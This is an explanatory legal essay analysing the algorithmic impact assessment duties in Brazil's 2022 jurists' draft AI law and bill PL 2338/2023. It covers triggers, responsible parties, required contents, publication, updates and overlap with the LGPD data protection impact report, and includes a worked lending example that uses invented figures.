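# Algorithmic impact assessment in the Brazilian jurists' draft AI law

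## When the jurists' draft requires an assessment, and who must carry it out

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented process for identifying whom an AI system could harm, how badly and how probably, reducing those risks, and monitoring what remains while the system is in use. The draft AI law that a commission of jurists delivered to Brazil's Senate on 6 December 2022 requires this assessment only for high-risk systems, meaning those used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit rating or medical diagnosis. The draft became bill PL 2338/2023. The Senate passed a later version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), so the duty is still a proposal.

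### The commission and its reasons

On 17 February 2022, the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created an 18-member commission to draft a single replacement for three AI bills already before the Senate, from 2019, 2020 and 2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member who compiles and presents the text. The commission held twelve public panels and received 102 written submissions. It then split into five subgroups, one of which handled both risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment, as Cueva recounted in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the Senate's record of the handover. Pacheco introduced the resulting bill on 3 May 2023, according to IDP's *Draft bill introduced to regulate Artificial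 Intelligence in Brazil* (2023), a notice from the institute where Mendes also teaches.

The jurists' draft gives impact assessment its own section partly because of a criticism raised at the hearings. The researcher Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes pointed out there that none of the three earlier bills contained a procedure for assessing risk. Mendes repeated the criticism when she summed up the hearings on 18 May, as recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). She added that everyone seemed to treat risk analysis as the main guide for regulation, but the procedure still had to be developed.

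In the explanatory memorandum that opens Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the final report containing the draft, the commission justified giving impact assessment its own section by pointing to its leading role in existing and planned American and European regulation. That reason is weak on its own, especially since the commission insists in the same memorandum that the law should not transplant foreign rules. The commission's argument about information is stronger. A company usually knows far more about its system than the people whose loan or job depends on it, and the commission named reducing this asymmetry as one of the proposal's main aims. It wanted the assessments to have a public character so that outsiders could scrutinise the risks and debate which to accept.

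The wording of the articles is the commission's, and Cueva's own part in it is easy to overstate. At the first meeting, on 30 March 2022, he drew attention to the European Union's drafts, which regulated by risk and set heavier rules for some activities, and warned that it was risky to answer questions that nobody had yet formulated (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). When the commission approved the report on 1 December, he described the text as reflecting the consensus, "or at least the average", of the opinions gathered in the hearings, the international seminar and the academic literature. A little later in the same meeting, he called it perhaps an average opinion of all the members (Senado Federal, *Reunião 01/12/2022*, 2022). None of these remarks was about impact assessment in particular, and at the handover five days later he mentioned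 it only when he listed the subgroups. Mendes stressed that the members had agreed on the text unanimously, which she said they had not expected.

### How a system comes to need an assessment

The draft defines a provider as a person or body, public or private, that develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to market it or use it in its own service, under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges. A company that has built software to rank job applicants is one example. Article 13 requires the company to carry out a preliminary assessment before the launch, which consists of deciding the system's degree of risk and keeping a record of the decision.

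Mendes told the commission that this step was very simple, because the provider only has to check whether the system is on the list of high-risk uses. That list is in article 17 and has fourteen items. Recruitment is there, together with promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers. The others are:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control and water and electricity networks
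- education and vocational training, including admissions and the monitoring of students
- access to essential public and private services
- creditworthiness
- the dispatch of emergency services
- the administration of justice
- autonomous vehicles, where they could endanger people physically
- health applications, including help with diagnosis
- biometric identification
- criminal investigation and public security
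- the analysis of large datasets by police to find patterns in crime
- investigations by administrative authorities
- migration and border control

The ranking software is therefore a high-risk system, and under article 22 an algorithmic impact assessment becomes compulsory. (A few uses never get this far. Article 14 prohibits some systems outright, such as universal social scoring by the state where it is illegitimate or disproportionate, and no assessment can rescue them.)

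Mendes explained that the commission meant the list to be exhaustive so that companies could know which uses it covered. The list gives more certainty than an open-ended test of "significant risk" would, but some items are vague. "Applications in the area of health" could cover a clinic's appointment scheduler as well as a tumour detector, and somebody has to decide which private services count as essential. Under article 18, the competent authority, the federal body that would enforce the law, may also add uses that meet at least one of nine criteria, including large scale, harm that is hard to reverse, effects on a vulnerable group, and opacity that hinders supervision. Before adding a use, it must consult any regulator for the sector, hold a public consultation and a hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. This process is slow given how fast the technology changes, but it protects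 companies from sudden changes to the list.

Since the list goes by purpose, the same language model might be high-risk when it sorts job applications but not when it drafts advertisements. Article 13 addresses this by requiring providers of general-purpose systems to include the purposes they indicate for the system in their preliminary assessment. However, a customer might put the model to a listed use that the provider never indicated. The provider must classify the system, and the duty in article 22 depends on that classification. A customer that builds its own product on the model may well become a provider itself, but the text applies less clearly to one that simply starts using a general chatbot to screen applicants.

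Letting providers classify their own systems has a more basic weakness, because they can avoid work by choosing a label below high-risk. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk must document the decision for accountability, but article 22 does not require it to send the authority anything. Public bodies, by contrast, must publish their preliminary assessments under article 21, whatever the degree of risk. The authority may later reclassify a system, after giving notice, and may order an algorithmic impact assessment to inform an ongoing investigation, even if nobody has yet classified the system as high-risk. If it then reclassifies the system as high-risk, the assessment and the other governance measures for such systems become mandatory, and the provider may face penalties if its preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

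*Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) keeps the substance of the draft's provisions on the definitions, the preliminary assessment, the power to reclassify and the fourteen items.

How well the remedy works depends on whether the authority learns of the system. It might do so after something has gone wrong, either from the report that article 31 requires for a serious incident or from a petition by someone whose complaint to the system's operator has gone unresolved.

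### Who does the work

Article 22 places the duty on "AI agents", which here means providers and operators, not autonomous software. An operator is anyone who uses an AI system in their own name or for their own benefit, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Mendes said the commission had avoided the word "user", common in foreign texts, because Brazilians would take it to mean the consumer. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is only an operator, while a bank that develops its own credit-scoring system and uses it on customers is both a provider and an operator.

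Article 23 requires the professional or team carrying out the assessment to have the necessary technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and "functional independence". The authority is to decide by regulation when professionals from outside the provider must carry out or audit the assessment.

Suppose the maker of the hiring software assigns the assessment to its own compliance lawyer and two of its data scientists. This looks permissible. If outsiders are necessary only in the cases that the authority specifies, insiders must be acceptable in the rest, and these three may well have the required knowledge between them. It is less clear whether they would be functionally independent. The phrase probably means that assessors can reach their conclusions without instructions from the people who want to sell the product. It can hardly mean independence from the company, because then every assessor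 would be an outsider and the authority would have nothing to decide. But the draft doesn't define the phrase, and it doesn't say whom the assessors report to, whether the company may dismiss them over an unwelcome finding, or whether a data scientist who trained the model may help assess it. The authority could fill the gap, since article 32 empowers it to set procedures and requirements for impact assessments. Until it did, a company could call almost any internal arrangement independent, and an inspector would have little basis in the law itself for disputing the claim.

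On the face of article 22, the hospital must carry out an assessment, because it is an AI agent and its diagnostic system is high-risk. The assessment includes how the system works and how its tests turned out, but the hospital did not build the system or run those tests. Under article 20, operators are to have general information about how the model works, including the logic and criteria behind its results, and, on request, enough information to interpret particular results. Both are subject to trade secrecy. This information might be enough for a doctor to understand why the system flagged a scan, but probably not to find out whether the system misses more tumours in one group of patients than in another. Nothing in the draft obliges the vendor to hand over its test data or its full impact assessment. The hospital could test the system on its own patients or negotiate better access in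 the purchase contract, though a large hospital chain would be more likely to get that access than a municipal clinic.

The vendor does not know how tired the hospital's radiologists are, which patients they see, or whether anyone overrules the system. It would be sensible for the vendor to assess the system and the hospital to assess its use, with each giving the other the information it needs. The draft allows this arrangement but does not require it. Article 22 is equally compatible with two complete assessments or one joint document, and it leaves open whether a good assessment by the provider discharges the operator's duty. That question has financial consequences because article 27 makes providers and operators of high-risk systems liable for damage without proof of fault, each according to its part in causing it. The Senate's committee later changed the rules on who must carry out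 an assessment.

The clause on outside assessors also fits operators badly, because it refers to professionals external to the *provider*. Read literally, it covers the hospital's own staff when they assess a system the hospital bought, even though they work for the organisation whose use of the system is in question. The commission may have had developers in mind.

### Sharing, sanctions and timing

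Once a system counts as high-risk, the authority must receive both the preliminary assessment and the algorithmic impact assessment. Mendes argued on 1 December that a central authority was needed partly to receive and examine impact reports, and also to update the high-risk list and check that companies meet their obligations. The draft accordingly requires the executive branch to designate such a body.

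The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the draft's text does not fully support it. Article 22 provides for notification, not a licence, so the provider does not have to wait for an answer. The authority's tasks in article 32 do not include a duty to review each assessment or to approve it within some period. An authority with a small staff could lawfully read an assessment only after receiving a complaint.

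Article 36 sets sanctions for breaches of the law in general, with no separate penalty for a missing or careless assessment. They range from a warning to the partial or total suspension, temporary or permanent, of the system's development, supply or operation. They also include publication of the offence, exclusion from regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new technology) for up to five years, and a ban on processing particular databases. Fines can reach R$50 million per offence, and for private companies up to 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes. If both limits apply together, as the wording suggests, a company with revenue of R$100 million risks at most R$2 million per offence, and the R$50 million ceiling lowers the maximum fine only once revenue passes R$2.5 billion. For a very large company, suspension is likely to matter more than the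 fine.

Assessments also count in a company's favour when the authority sets a penalty. Under article 36, the authority must consider whether the offender has repeatedly and demonstrably used internal procedures that can minimise risk, including algorithmic impact analysis.

No article of the draft expressly requires the algorithmic impact assessment to be ready before launch, although Mendes reported in May that there had been a call at the hearings for a compulsory analysis before a technology reaches the market. Before launch, the draft requires the preliminary assessment (article 13) and the technical documentation of high-risk systems (article 19). The algorithmic impact assessment is due "whenever" the preliminary assessment shows high risk, and the agents must then continue it throughout the system's life.

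The earlier deadline is arguably implied. The classification that triggers the duty happens before launch, and article 24 has a separate rule for unexpected risks that agents discover after a system is on the market, which would make most sense if they had already looked for the expected ones. An assessment that begins with "preparation" would also make little sense as a precaution if it came after thousands of people had been refused a job. However, the commission wrote "before" twice in neighbouring articles and did not write it here. The implied deadline seems the better reading of the draft as a whole, but a provider that launched its hiring software with the assessment still in progress would have an arguable defence.

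## What the assessment must contain, publish and update

Article 24 of the jurists' draft, printed in the Senado Federal's final report, requires at least four steps: preparation, understanding the risk, mitigating the risks found, and monitoring. It does not define them. Soon afterwards, Lemos, Buarque and colleagues (2023) added detail in *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais*, a guide written for LAPIN, an independent research centre on internet policy in Brasília. The guide has eight steps, which they match to the draft's four.

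In their version, preparation means describing the system in detail, checking that its purpose is lawful and deciding whether to involve outsiders. The assessors then identify and evaluate the risks. Mitigation means choosing safeguards, checking that the result is proportionate to the purpose, and deciding whether the remaining risk is high enough to consult a supervisory authority. Their monitoring stage consists of documentation and publication, which is a loose match because a published document doesn't show how the system is performing a year later. Article 20 of the draft is more useful here because it requires automatic logs that providers and operators can use to check for inaccuracy and discrimination while the system runs.

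### The nine items

Whatever method the assessors follow, they must consider and record at least nine things. The list begins with the system's risks and benefits. The risks are those known or foreseeable when the provider developed the system, and any others one could reasonably expect.

International bodies disagree on whether an impact assessment should cover benefits. Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) compare the Brazilian bill with foreign rules in *Temas centrais de regulação de IA*. (Bruno Bioni sat on the jurists' commission and coordinated one of its subgroups, so he is partly judging his own work.) They report that a Council of Europe committee wanted assessments to look only for possible human rights violations, and to leave the weighing of benefits to the later decision on whether to use the system. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics includes both benefits and risks to human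 rights in the same assessment. The draft also requires a record of both, but it has no rule for weighing one against the other.

The assessment must also cover the likelihood of harm, including the number of people the system could affect, and its severity, including the effort needed to mitigate it. Bioni and colleagues find the same distinction in the work of the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, for whom likelihood combines the chance of harm with the number of people exposed. A system with a lower error rate can harm more people if it judges more of them. An error rate of 1% harms 10,000 people if the system judges a million, while a rate of 10% harms 50 if it judges 500. Risk assessors commonly grade risks on three to five levels, from low to very high, but the draft prescribes no scale, so two competent teams could give the same system different grades.

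The assessors must also record the system's logic and the process and results of tests for effects on people's rights, especially discrimination. The draft's definition of indirect discrimination covers an apparently neutral criterion that puts a specific group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. A company therefore has to compare results between groups, even if it can show that its model doesn't use an applicant's race.

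The remaining items concern what the company does about the risks:

- training and awareness-raising about the risks (for people, presumably, not for the model)
- mitigation measures, together with a statement and justification of the residual risk, the risk that remains after those measures, and frequent quality-control tests
- measures to inform the public, especially potential users, about residual risks, above all where there is serious danger to health or safety

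Two criticisms of the 2023 bill, which adopted these rules, concern what the list leaves out. Bioni and colleagues call it timid about social rights because it doesn't expressly mention effects on work or the environment. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, want companies to document how much energy, water and other resources their systems use. They cite a Google data centre under construction in Uruguay that could use 7.6 million litres of water a day in summer, equal to the daily drinking water of 55,000 people.

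According to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022), Juliano Maranhão explained at the meeting that approved the report that the members had deliberately concentrated on relations between providers, operators, users and the people affected. They left the environment and employment to later policy. Bioni and colleagues defend a short list more generally, arguing that the legal method should be a minimum that assessments can exceed, because detailed prescriptions would make the tool too rigid for a changing technology. That is a good reason not to prescribe a risk matrix in the law, but a weaker one for leaving out a whole category of harm. The authority could still add one, since article 24 lets it set further criteria.

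### When speculative evidence counts

Article 24 applies the precautionary principle to systems that could cause effects that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. The assessment of such a system must also take into account evidence that is "incipient, incomplete or speculative".

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system has passed its main tests, but doctors at another hospital suspect, from a dozen cases, that it misses tumours in younger patients. A dozen cases prove very little, but the assessors must address the suspicion because a missed tumour may be fatal. They could reasonably leave out a suspicion with so little evidence if the system only recommended appointment times.

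The draft requires assessors only to take the evidence into account. They may conclude that the suspicion is unfounded, and the draft doesn't specify how much weight to give the evidence or require the hospital to suspend the system in the meantime. The rule is also somewhat circular, because it applies only if the system *could* cause irreversible harm, and the evidence for that may itself be speculative. The sensible reading is that a plausible route to such harm is enough. If assessors demanded solid proof of irreversibility, the rule wouldn't apply in the cases for which the commission presumably wrote it.

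### A worked example: the lender

The draft lists credit rating as a high-risk use. In an example with invented numbers, a lender uses an AI system to rate 100,000 loan applicants a year, 20,000 of them from the poor outskirts of a city.

The harm to be assessed is wrongful refusal, where the lender turns down someone who would have repaid. This is hard to measure because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore runs a trial, making small loans to a random sample of applicants the system would have refused, and uses their repayments to estimate the total number of wrongful refusals. It then finds that one cause is that the system treats irregular income as a sign of default, and many people on the outskirts do informal work. The lender adds rent and electricity payment records to the data, has staff review borderline refusals, and repeats the trial.

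| | Outskirts | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per year | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Would repay | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Wrongly refused before mitigation | 1,800 (15%) | 3,000 (5%) |
| Wrongly refused after mitigation | 960 (8%) | 3,000 (5%) |

Before mitigation, the lender wrongly refuses 4,800 of the 72,000 people who would repay. The average is 6.7%, but good borrowers from the outskirts are three times as likely to be refused as those from elsewhere. After mitigation the ratio is 1.6, and the lender still wrongly refuses 3,960 people a year. It has to justify this residual risk. It might argue that a lower threshold would also harm borrowers, because many more would get loans they can't repay. A serious justification would estimate how many more, but the draft sets no standard for what makes a justification adequate.

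The precaution rule may also apply. The lender can reverse a refusal by offering the loan later, but that won't help an applicant who has meanwhile lost the chance to buy a house.

Article 26 requires publication of the assessment's "conclusions". These must include at least the system's intended purpose, its context of use and its scope in place and time; the mitigation measures and the level of residual risk; and a description of how affected groups took part, if they did. For the lender, the full record and the minimum that must be published would differ roughly as follows.

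| Subject | In the full record | In the public minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Rating of personal-loan applicants in one city, from January | Yes |
| Risks and benefits | Wrongful refusals; quicker and cheaper decisions | No |
| Likelihood | 4,800 wrongful refusals a year before mitigation, by group | No |
| Severity | Dearer loans elsewhere, lost purchases; effort needed to put refusals right | No |
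| System logic | Types of data used and how they affect the rating | No |
| Tests | Design of the trial; rates of 15% and 5% | No |
| Training | Course for loan officers on the system's errors | No |
| Mitigation | Payment records; staff review | Yes |
| Residual risk | Rates of 8% and 5%; 3,960 people; justification | The level, perhaps without numbers |
| Public warnings | Text of a notice to applicants | No, but applicants would see the notice |
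| Participation | Meetings with residents of the outskirts, if any | Yes, if any took place |

A reader of the public version might therefore learn that the lender reviews borderline refusals and considers the residual risk "moderate", but not that the system had refused good borrowers from the outskirts three times as often. Arguably, a finding this important is a "conclusion" that the lender must publish, since the three listed elements are only a minimum. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the lender to publish only those three.

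### Publicity and trade secrets

Companies may leave trade and industrial secrets out of even the minimum information they must publish. The lender might claim that its use of electricity bills is a secret and publish only that it had "added further data". The draft doesn't define what counts as secret in an assessment or require a company to justify an omission, though the authority could regulate the form of the published information.

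The public conclusions go into a database of high-risk AI that the authority must create and maintain under article 43. In its explanatory memorandum, the commission promises a public database "with the respective impact assessments", which suggests whole assessments, but the article covers only their public documents, again subject to secrecy. According to Bioni and colleagues, people could use the database to find out which systems affect them, and companies could use it to learn from one another's assessments. Summaries with little detail would limit the second use more, because another lender could hardly copy a test without seeing its design.

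An applicant who has been refused could get some information in other ways. Article 8 entitles affected people to an explanation of the main factors in a decision, normally within 15 days. Article 7 entitles them to information about the system's accuracy and the measures against discrimination, but only before "contracting or using" the system. Azevedo and colleagues point out that when a bank rates someone's credit, the bank uses the system, not the applicant. Article 7 might therefore not cover the applicant.

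Their main objection to the bill's treatment of secrecy is that the state should be able to audit AI systems regardless of industrial secrets. They also want outside researchers to have a role, because a company's own account of its system reflects its interests. Article 22 partly answers this objection. It requires companies to share the assessment with the authority and makes no exception for secrets, so the authority gets more information than the public. But the assessment is still the company's own account, and an auditor could rerun the lender's trial or find a group that the lender never tested.

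The critics' suggested text would also protect trade secrets. It would bar audits from requiring access that violates them, unless the authority strictly needs that access to check compliance and has a well-founded suspicion of a breach. The critics and the commission therefore differ less than the phrase "regardless of industrial secrets" suggests, although an express power to audit would still be worth having.

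The draft goes further for public bodies. Article 21 requires them to publish their preliminary assessments too, preferably on their websites. Mendes described the rule more broadly at the meeting on 1 December 2022, where Senado Federal recorded her as saying that public bodies would publish the preliminary assessments "and also the impact reports".

The final text of article 21 doesn't include those reports. It does say that the duty is without prejudice to article 43, which covers the database, so Mendes may have conflated the two provisions. Or she may have been describing an earlier wording. Cueva told the same meeting that small formal adjustments were still to come, but removing a duty to publish whole reports would have been a substantive change. Pacheco introduced the written text, under which a public hospital publishes its preliminary assessment in full but only the conclusions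 of its algorithmic impact assessment. Azevedo and colleagues proposed requiring public bodies to publish the entire assessment of each high-risk system, which would have put the duty Mendes described into law.

Before using a high-risk system, a public body must hold a public consultation and a hearing, with information on the data, the general logic and the test results. People could therefore see the test results for a public hospital's system, even though a private lender could keep the results for its own system confidential.

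### Updates and participation

Under article 25, the assessment is a continuous process throughout the system's life, with periodic updates. Articles 24 and 25 both provide for the authority to set the intervals, but only article 24 adds that it should consider the system's life cycle and field of application. Until the authority sets the intervals, updates are compulsory but have no deadline.

The draft also lacks an express duty to update the assessment when the system changes. Canada's rules for automated decisions in government require a review when a system's functions or scope change, and a 2023 California bill combined annual assessments with new ones after significant updates, as Bioni and colleagues show. If the lender also began using its system for mortgages, an assessment made for small personal loans would be out of date. The word "continuous" in the draft supports immediate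 revision, but a fixed trigger for updates would be easier to enforce.

A company that learns of an unexpected risk to people's rights after launch must immediately inform the authorities and the people affected. If the lender discovered that its system misreads the incomes of people with two jobs, it couldn't wait for the next update. It is less clear whether it would have to tell only current applicants or also those it refused last year. Oddly, the duty to report a new risk is stricter on paper than the duty to report a serious incident that has already happened, for which article 31 gives companies a "reasonable period" defined by the authority.

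For the first assessment, article 24 only allows the authority to require the participation of affected social groups, depending on the risk and the organisation's economic size. Oddly, article 25 makes public participation compulsory for updates, through a consultation of interested parties that may be simplified. Unless the authority intervenes, a private lender can therefore design, test and launch its system without speaking to anyone from the outskirts. It must consult only when it updates the assessment, after people have already been refused and when changes cost more.

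There are some reasons to consult the public when the assessment is updated rather than when it is first made. After a year of use, there are real results to discuss and the people affected are easier to find. A small company might also struggle to organise a consultation before it has any customers. But the commission may not have intended this order. Article 25 provides that the update "will also" include public participation, which may mean that the commission assumed the first assessment would include it.

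Bioni and colleagues note that the bill provides for participation only when an assessment is updated, and they argue that participation should run through the whole process. In their view, participants should receive preliminary documents so that they can make their own evaluation, and their contributions should be able to change the outcome. For comparison, they cite the European Parliament's 2023 version of the EU's AI Act, which gave representatives of affected people six weeks to respond to an assessment but exempted small and medium-sized companies.

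In the draft's defence, public bodies must always consult beforehand, and the authority can make early participation compulsory for large or risky systems, though it might never use this power. Even the compulsory consultation requires little of the lender. "Interested parties" could include its investors, a simplified procedure could be an online form, and the lender has no express duty to answer what people write. Article 26 doesn't clearly help, because it requires companies to describe publicly the participation under article 24. Read literally, this leaves out the consultations at updates, which are the only ones companies are certain to hold.

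### When the risk cannot be reduced

Suppose the lender's mitigation fails and the rate on the outskirts stays at 15%. Under Article 21, use of the system "will be discontinued" if the risks found in the algorithmic impact assessment cannot be eliminated or substantially mitigated. It is doubtful whether this binds a private lender.

The duty to stop probably applies only to public bodies. The sentence that creates it is a paragraph of article 21, whose opening words introduce additional measures for public bodies, and in Brazilian statutes a paragraph normally completes or qualifies the opening words of its article. If the commission had wanted a general duty, the obvious place for it was among the rules on the assessment, one article later. Some evidence does favour a broader reading. The sentence doesn't mention public bodies, although the paragraph just before it does, and the sentence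 refers to the assessment under article 22, which private companies must also carry out.

Article 12 still applies to a private lender. It prohibits the use of AI systems that may lead to unlawful or abusive discrimination, including indirect discrimination. If the lender has no reasonable and legitimate justification for the gap, it is breaking the law regardless of its assessment's conclusions, and the authority can suspend the system as a sanction. The authority can also take preventive measures before or during proceedings if it has a well-founded fear of irreparable harm. Consumer law separately prohibits products that are highly dangerous to health or safety.

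The difficult case is a serious risk that breaks no other rule. A public body would have to stop, but it would be the first to judge whether its mitigation had been "substantial". A reduction from 15% to 8% might well qualify, even with 960 people still wrongly refused. A private company could record the risk honestly, justify it and continue. The guide by Lemos and colleagues offers an intermediate option, borrowed from European data protection law, in which a company consults the supervisory authority in advance if the residual risk is high. The draft has no such step, only the notification under article 22.

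## The assessment and the data protection impact report

A company whose AI system uses personal data may have to write a data protection impact report as well as an algorithmic impact assessment. Brazil's General Personal Data Protection Law (Law 13,709 of 2018, known as the LGPD) already provides for the report, in which an organisation describes its risky processing of personal data and its safeguards. The ANPD, the national data protection authority, can demand this report today, while the algorithmic impact assessment is still a proposal.

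### What the LGPD requires

Article 5, item XVII, gives the task to the controller, the person or organisation that decides what to do with the data. The report must describe processing that could create risks to civil liberties and fundamental rights, along with the measures, safeguards and mechanisms for reducing them. Article 38 allows the ANPD to order a controller to prepare a report, while respecting trade and industrial secrets. Its minimum contents are:

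- the types of data collected
- the method for collecting the data and keeping them secure
- the controller's analysis of its safeguards and other measures against risk

It is less clear whether a controller needs a report before the ANPD asks for one. Lemos and colleagues consider the report compulsory whenever processing could create the risks described in article 5. But article 5 only defines the report, and article 38 only lets the ANPD order one, so on a literal reading controllers have no general duty to prepare one in advance.

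In practice, the difference is small. The law firm Campos Thomaz's *Cartilha RIPD* (2023) advises organisations to have a report ready for high-risk processing, such as processing that involves large quantities of data, sensitive data or data about vulnerable people, because the ANPD can request it at any time. Prefeitura do Rio's *Modelo de Relatório de Impacto à Proteção de Dados Pessoais (RIPD)* (2023), a template written for Rio de Janeiro's city government, notes that controllers have to send the report to the ANPD only if it asks for it.

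The ANPD has less discretion over policing and defence. The LGPD (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018) largely exempts processing carried out solely for public security, national defence or criminal investigation, but article 4 requires the ANPD to request impact reports from those responsible.

The ANPD first published its guidance, a set of questions and answers, in April 2023, and a federal template, gov.br's *Modelo de RIPD* (2026), still relies on it. According to the law firm BMA, the ANPD wants the report to give enough detail for a broad understanding of the processing and its possible risks, including the project behind it, the information systems involved and every type of personal data. The ANPD also recommends finishing the report before the processing starts, as quoted in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara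 dos Deputados* (2025), a set of proposals from the research and training organisation Data Privacy Brasil.

Private controllers don't have to publish their reports, although the ANPD recommends it, as the law firm Tauil & Chequer Advogados explains in *LGPD e os esclarecimentos sobre o RIPD* (2023). Under article 32 of the LGPD, the ANPD may ask public bodies to publish theirs. The federal template recommends that data protection and security staff review a report before any publication, and that the published version indicate any omitted or summarised content.

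### How the two documents differ

| | Algorithmic impact assessment (jurists' draft) | Data protection impact report (LGPD) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Classification of the system as high-risk | An order from the ANPD; advisable beforehand if processing is high-risk |
| Responsible party | Provider and operator | Controller |
| Object | Effects of an AI system, with or without personal data | Processing of personal data, with or without AI |
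| Rights covered | Any rights the system could affect, as well as health and safety | Civil liberties and fundamental rights that the processing could affect |
| Minimum contents | Nine items, including benefits, logic, tests and residual risk | Types of data, collection and security methods, analysis of safeguards |
| Recipient | The competent authority, in every case | The ANPD, on request |
| Publicity | Conclusions are public, except for secrets | Voluntary for private controllers |
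| Updating | Continuous, with periodic updates | No interval in articles 5 or 38 |

The assessment and the data protection impact report differ less in the rights they cover than their names suggest. The report can cover rights beyond privacy because article 5 refers to fundamental rights in general, so a lender's report could deal with discrimination. But it covers only harm caused by the processing of personal data. Lemos and colleagues argue that the assessment is broader because it also covers the algorithm's own activity, its programming and its unpredictability.

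The contents of the two documents are also more similar in practice than in law. Tauil & Chequer's model form has spaces for the probability and impact of each risk, its treatment, and the residual risk. A controller that fills it in has already covered some of what article 24 of the draft would require, but would still have to add the system's benefits, logic and test results.

The draft uses "operator" (*operador*) for the professional user of an AI system, whereas the LGPD uses it for someone who processes data on a controller's behalf. An employer that screens applicants with bought software is an operator under the draft but a controller under the LGPD. The vendor that hosts the software is a provider under the draft and probably an operator under the LGPD.

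The jurists' draft, as published by Senado Federal, cites the LGPD by number in four places but never mentions the data protection impact report. The citations concern the correction and deletion of data (article 9), data that public bodies use (article 21), sanctions (article 36) and text and data mining (article 42). Readers therefore have to infer any link between the report and the algorithmic impact assessment. The safest inference is that both duties apply in full, since article 36 leaves the LGPD's sanctions in place and article 44 preserves rights under other laws. The draft doesn't forbid a company from combining the two documents in one file that meets both sets of rules.

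### Three cases

Suppose a water company uses AI to read pressure and chlorine sensors and close valves when the readings look abnormal. Safety devices in water networks are on the draft's high-risk list, so the company needs an algorithmic impact assessment. The assessment should cover, for example, how many homes would lose water after a false alarm and what would happen if the system missed contamination. The sensors record nothing about identifiable people, so the LGPD doesn't apply to their data and the company doesn't need a data protection impact report.

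This could change if the company added readings from household meters, because consumption at a known customer's address is personal data and can reveal when a home is empty. Even without the meter readings, a municipal water company would hold some personal data about its own engineers, because article 21 of the draft requires public bodies to record who used a high-risk system and for what purpose. Keeping this log would hardly count as high-risk processing, though.

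A hospital group might store the HIV test results of two million patients in an ordinary database that staff search by name. The draft defines an AI system as one designed to infer how to achieve objectives, using machine learning or approaches based on logic and knowledge representation. A database that only retrieves records doesn't do that, so the group would have no AI system to assess. It would still be an obvious candidate for an impact report, because it holds sensitive data on a large scale. The report would concentrate on leaks and on staff who look up their neighbours. If the group later used the records to train a diagnostic system, it would also need an assessment, and its report would have to cover the new use of the data.

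The reference to logic makes this boundary less certain than it looks. If the database also applied medical rules to recommend treatment, it might fall within the definition even without machine learning.

A hiring filter needs both documents, because recruitment is on the high-risk list and CVs are personal data. The case for a report is especially strong if the filter rejects people without human review, since the criteria in the Rio template include decisions based solely on automated processing. The report would cover which data the employer collects, how it protects them and what could happen to applicants as a result. The assessment would cover how the filter ranks people and whether it wrongly rejects more women than men, though both documents could reasonably discuss discrimination.

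### The clause on joint preparation

The Senate's temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, addressed the overlap. Article 30 of the June 2024 version by its rapporteur, Gomes (2024), lets an AI agent that must prepare a data protection impact report carry out the algorithmic impact assessment together with that report. This version predates the Senate's vote by six months, so its article numbers differ from those in the text that went to the Chamber of Deputies.

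The clause makes joint preparation optional and has no express rule on reusing content. The sensible reading is that a company can describe its data, risks and safeguards once, then add whatever each law requires separately. A finished data protection report wouldn't replace the assessment. Under article 31 of the same version, the assessment's conclusions would still be public, subject to secrecy, so a company that wanted to keep its report confidential would have to separate the two before publication.

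The clause is also written as if the same organisation owes both documents. This works for a bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system. With the bought hiring filter, the vendor knows how the model works but the employer is the controller of the applicants' data, and the clause doesn't include rules on how they should cooperate. The clause also applies only if the agent "has to" prepare a data protection report, and the LGPD is unclear about when that duty arises. If it arises only when the ANPD orders a report, few companies would strictly meet the condition before launch, although they could still combine the documents voluntarily.

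Timing is another difficulty. If the vendor trains the filter on 50,000 old CVs, it should, on the ANPD's advice, prepare its report before training begins, because training itself processes personal data. But the assessment needs test results, which don't exist until there is a model to test, so "together" can hardly mean at the same time. The vendor could start with the report and develop the assessment from it as the results arrive.

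### Duplicated work and conflicting findings

A more radical way to avoid duplication is to use the data protection report for AI as well. Lemos and colleagues describe how the British and Spanish data protection authorities start from its European equivalent when they evaluate AI risks, and they cite several academic articles in favour of using it to promote fairness. Their own method also takes its proportionality check from European data protection law. But data protection authorities naturally begin with the instrument they supervise, and relying on the data protection report would leave the water network without any assessment. The case for one shared method with two possible outputs is stronger.

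In its published position on the bill, *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD) do Projeto* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023), the ANPD accepts that the algorithmic impact assessment and the data protection impact report differ in scope. But it finds an undeniable correlation in their method, and in their content where AI systems process personal data. Facial recognition and AI in healthcare, it says, would certainly require both. The ANPD doesn't propose merging the two documents, but its main demand is that whichever authority supervises AI should align its work with the ANPD's.

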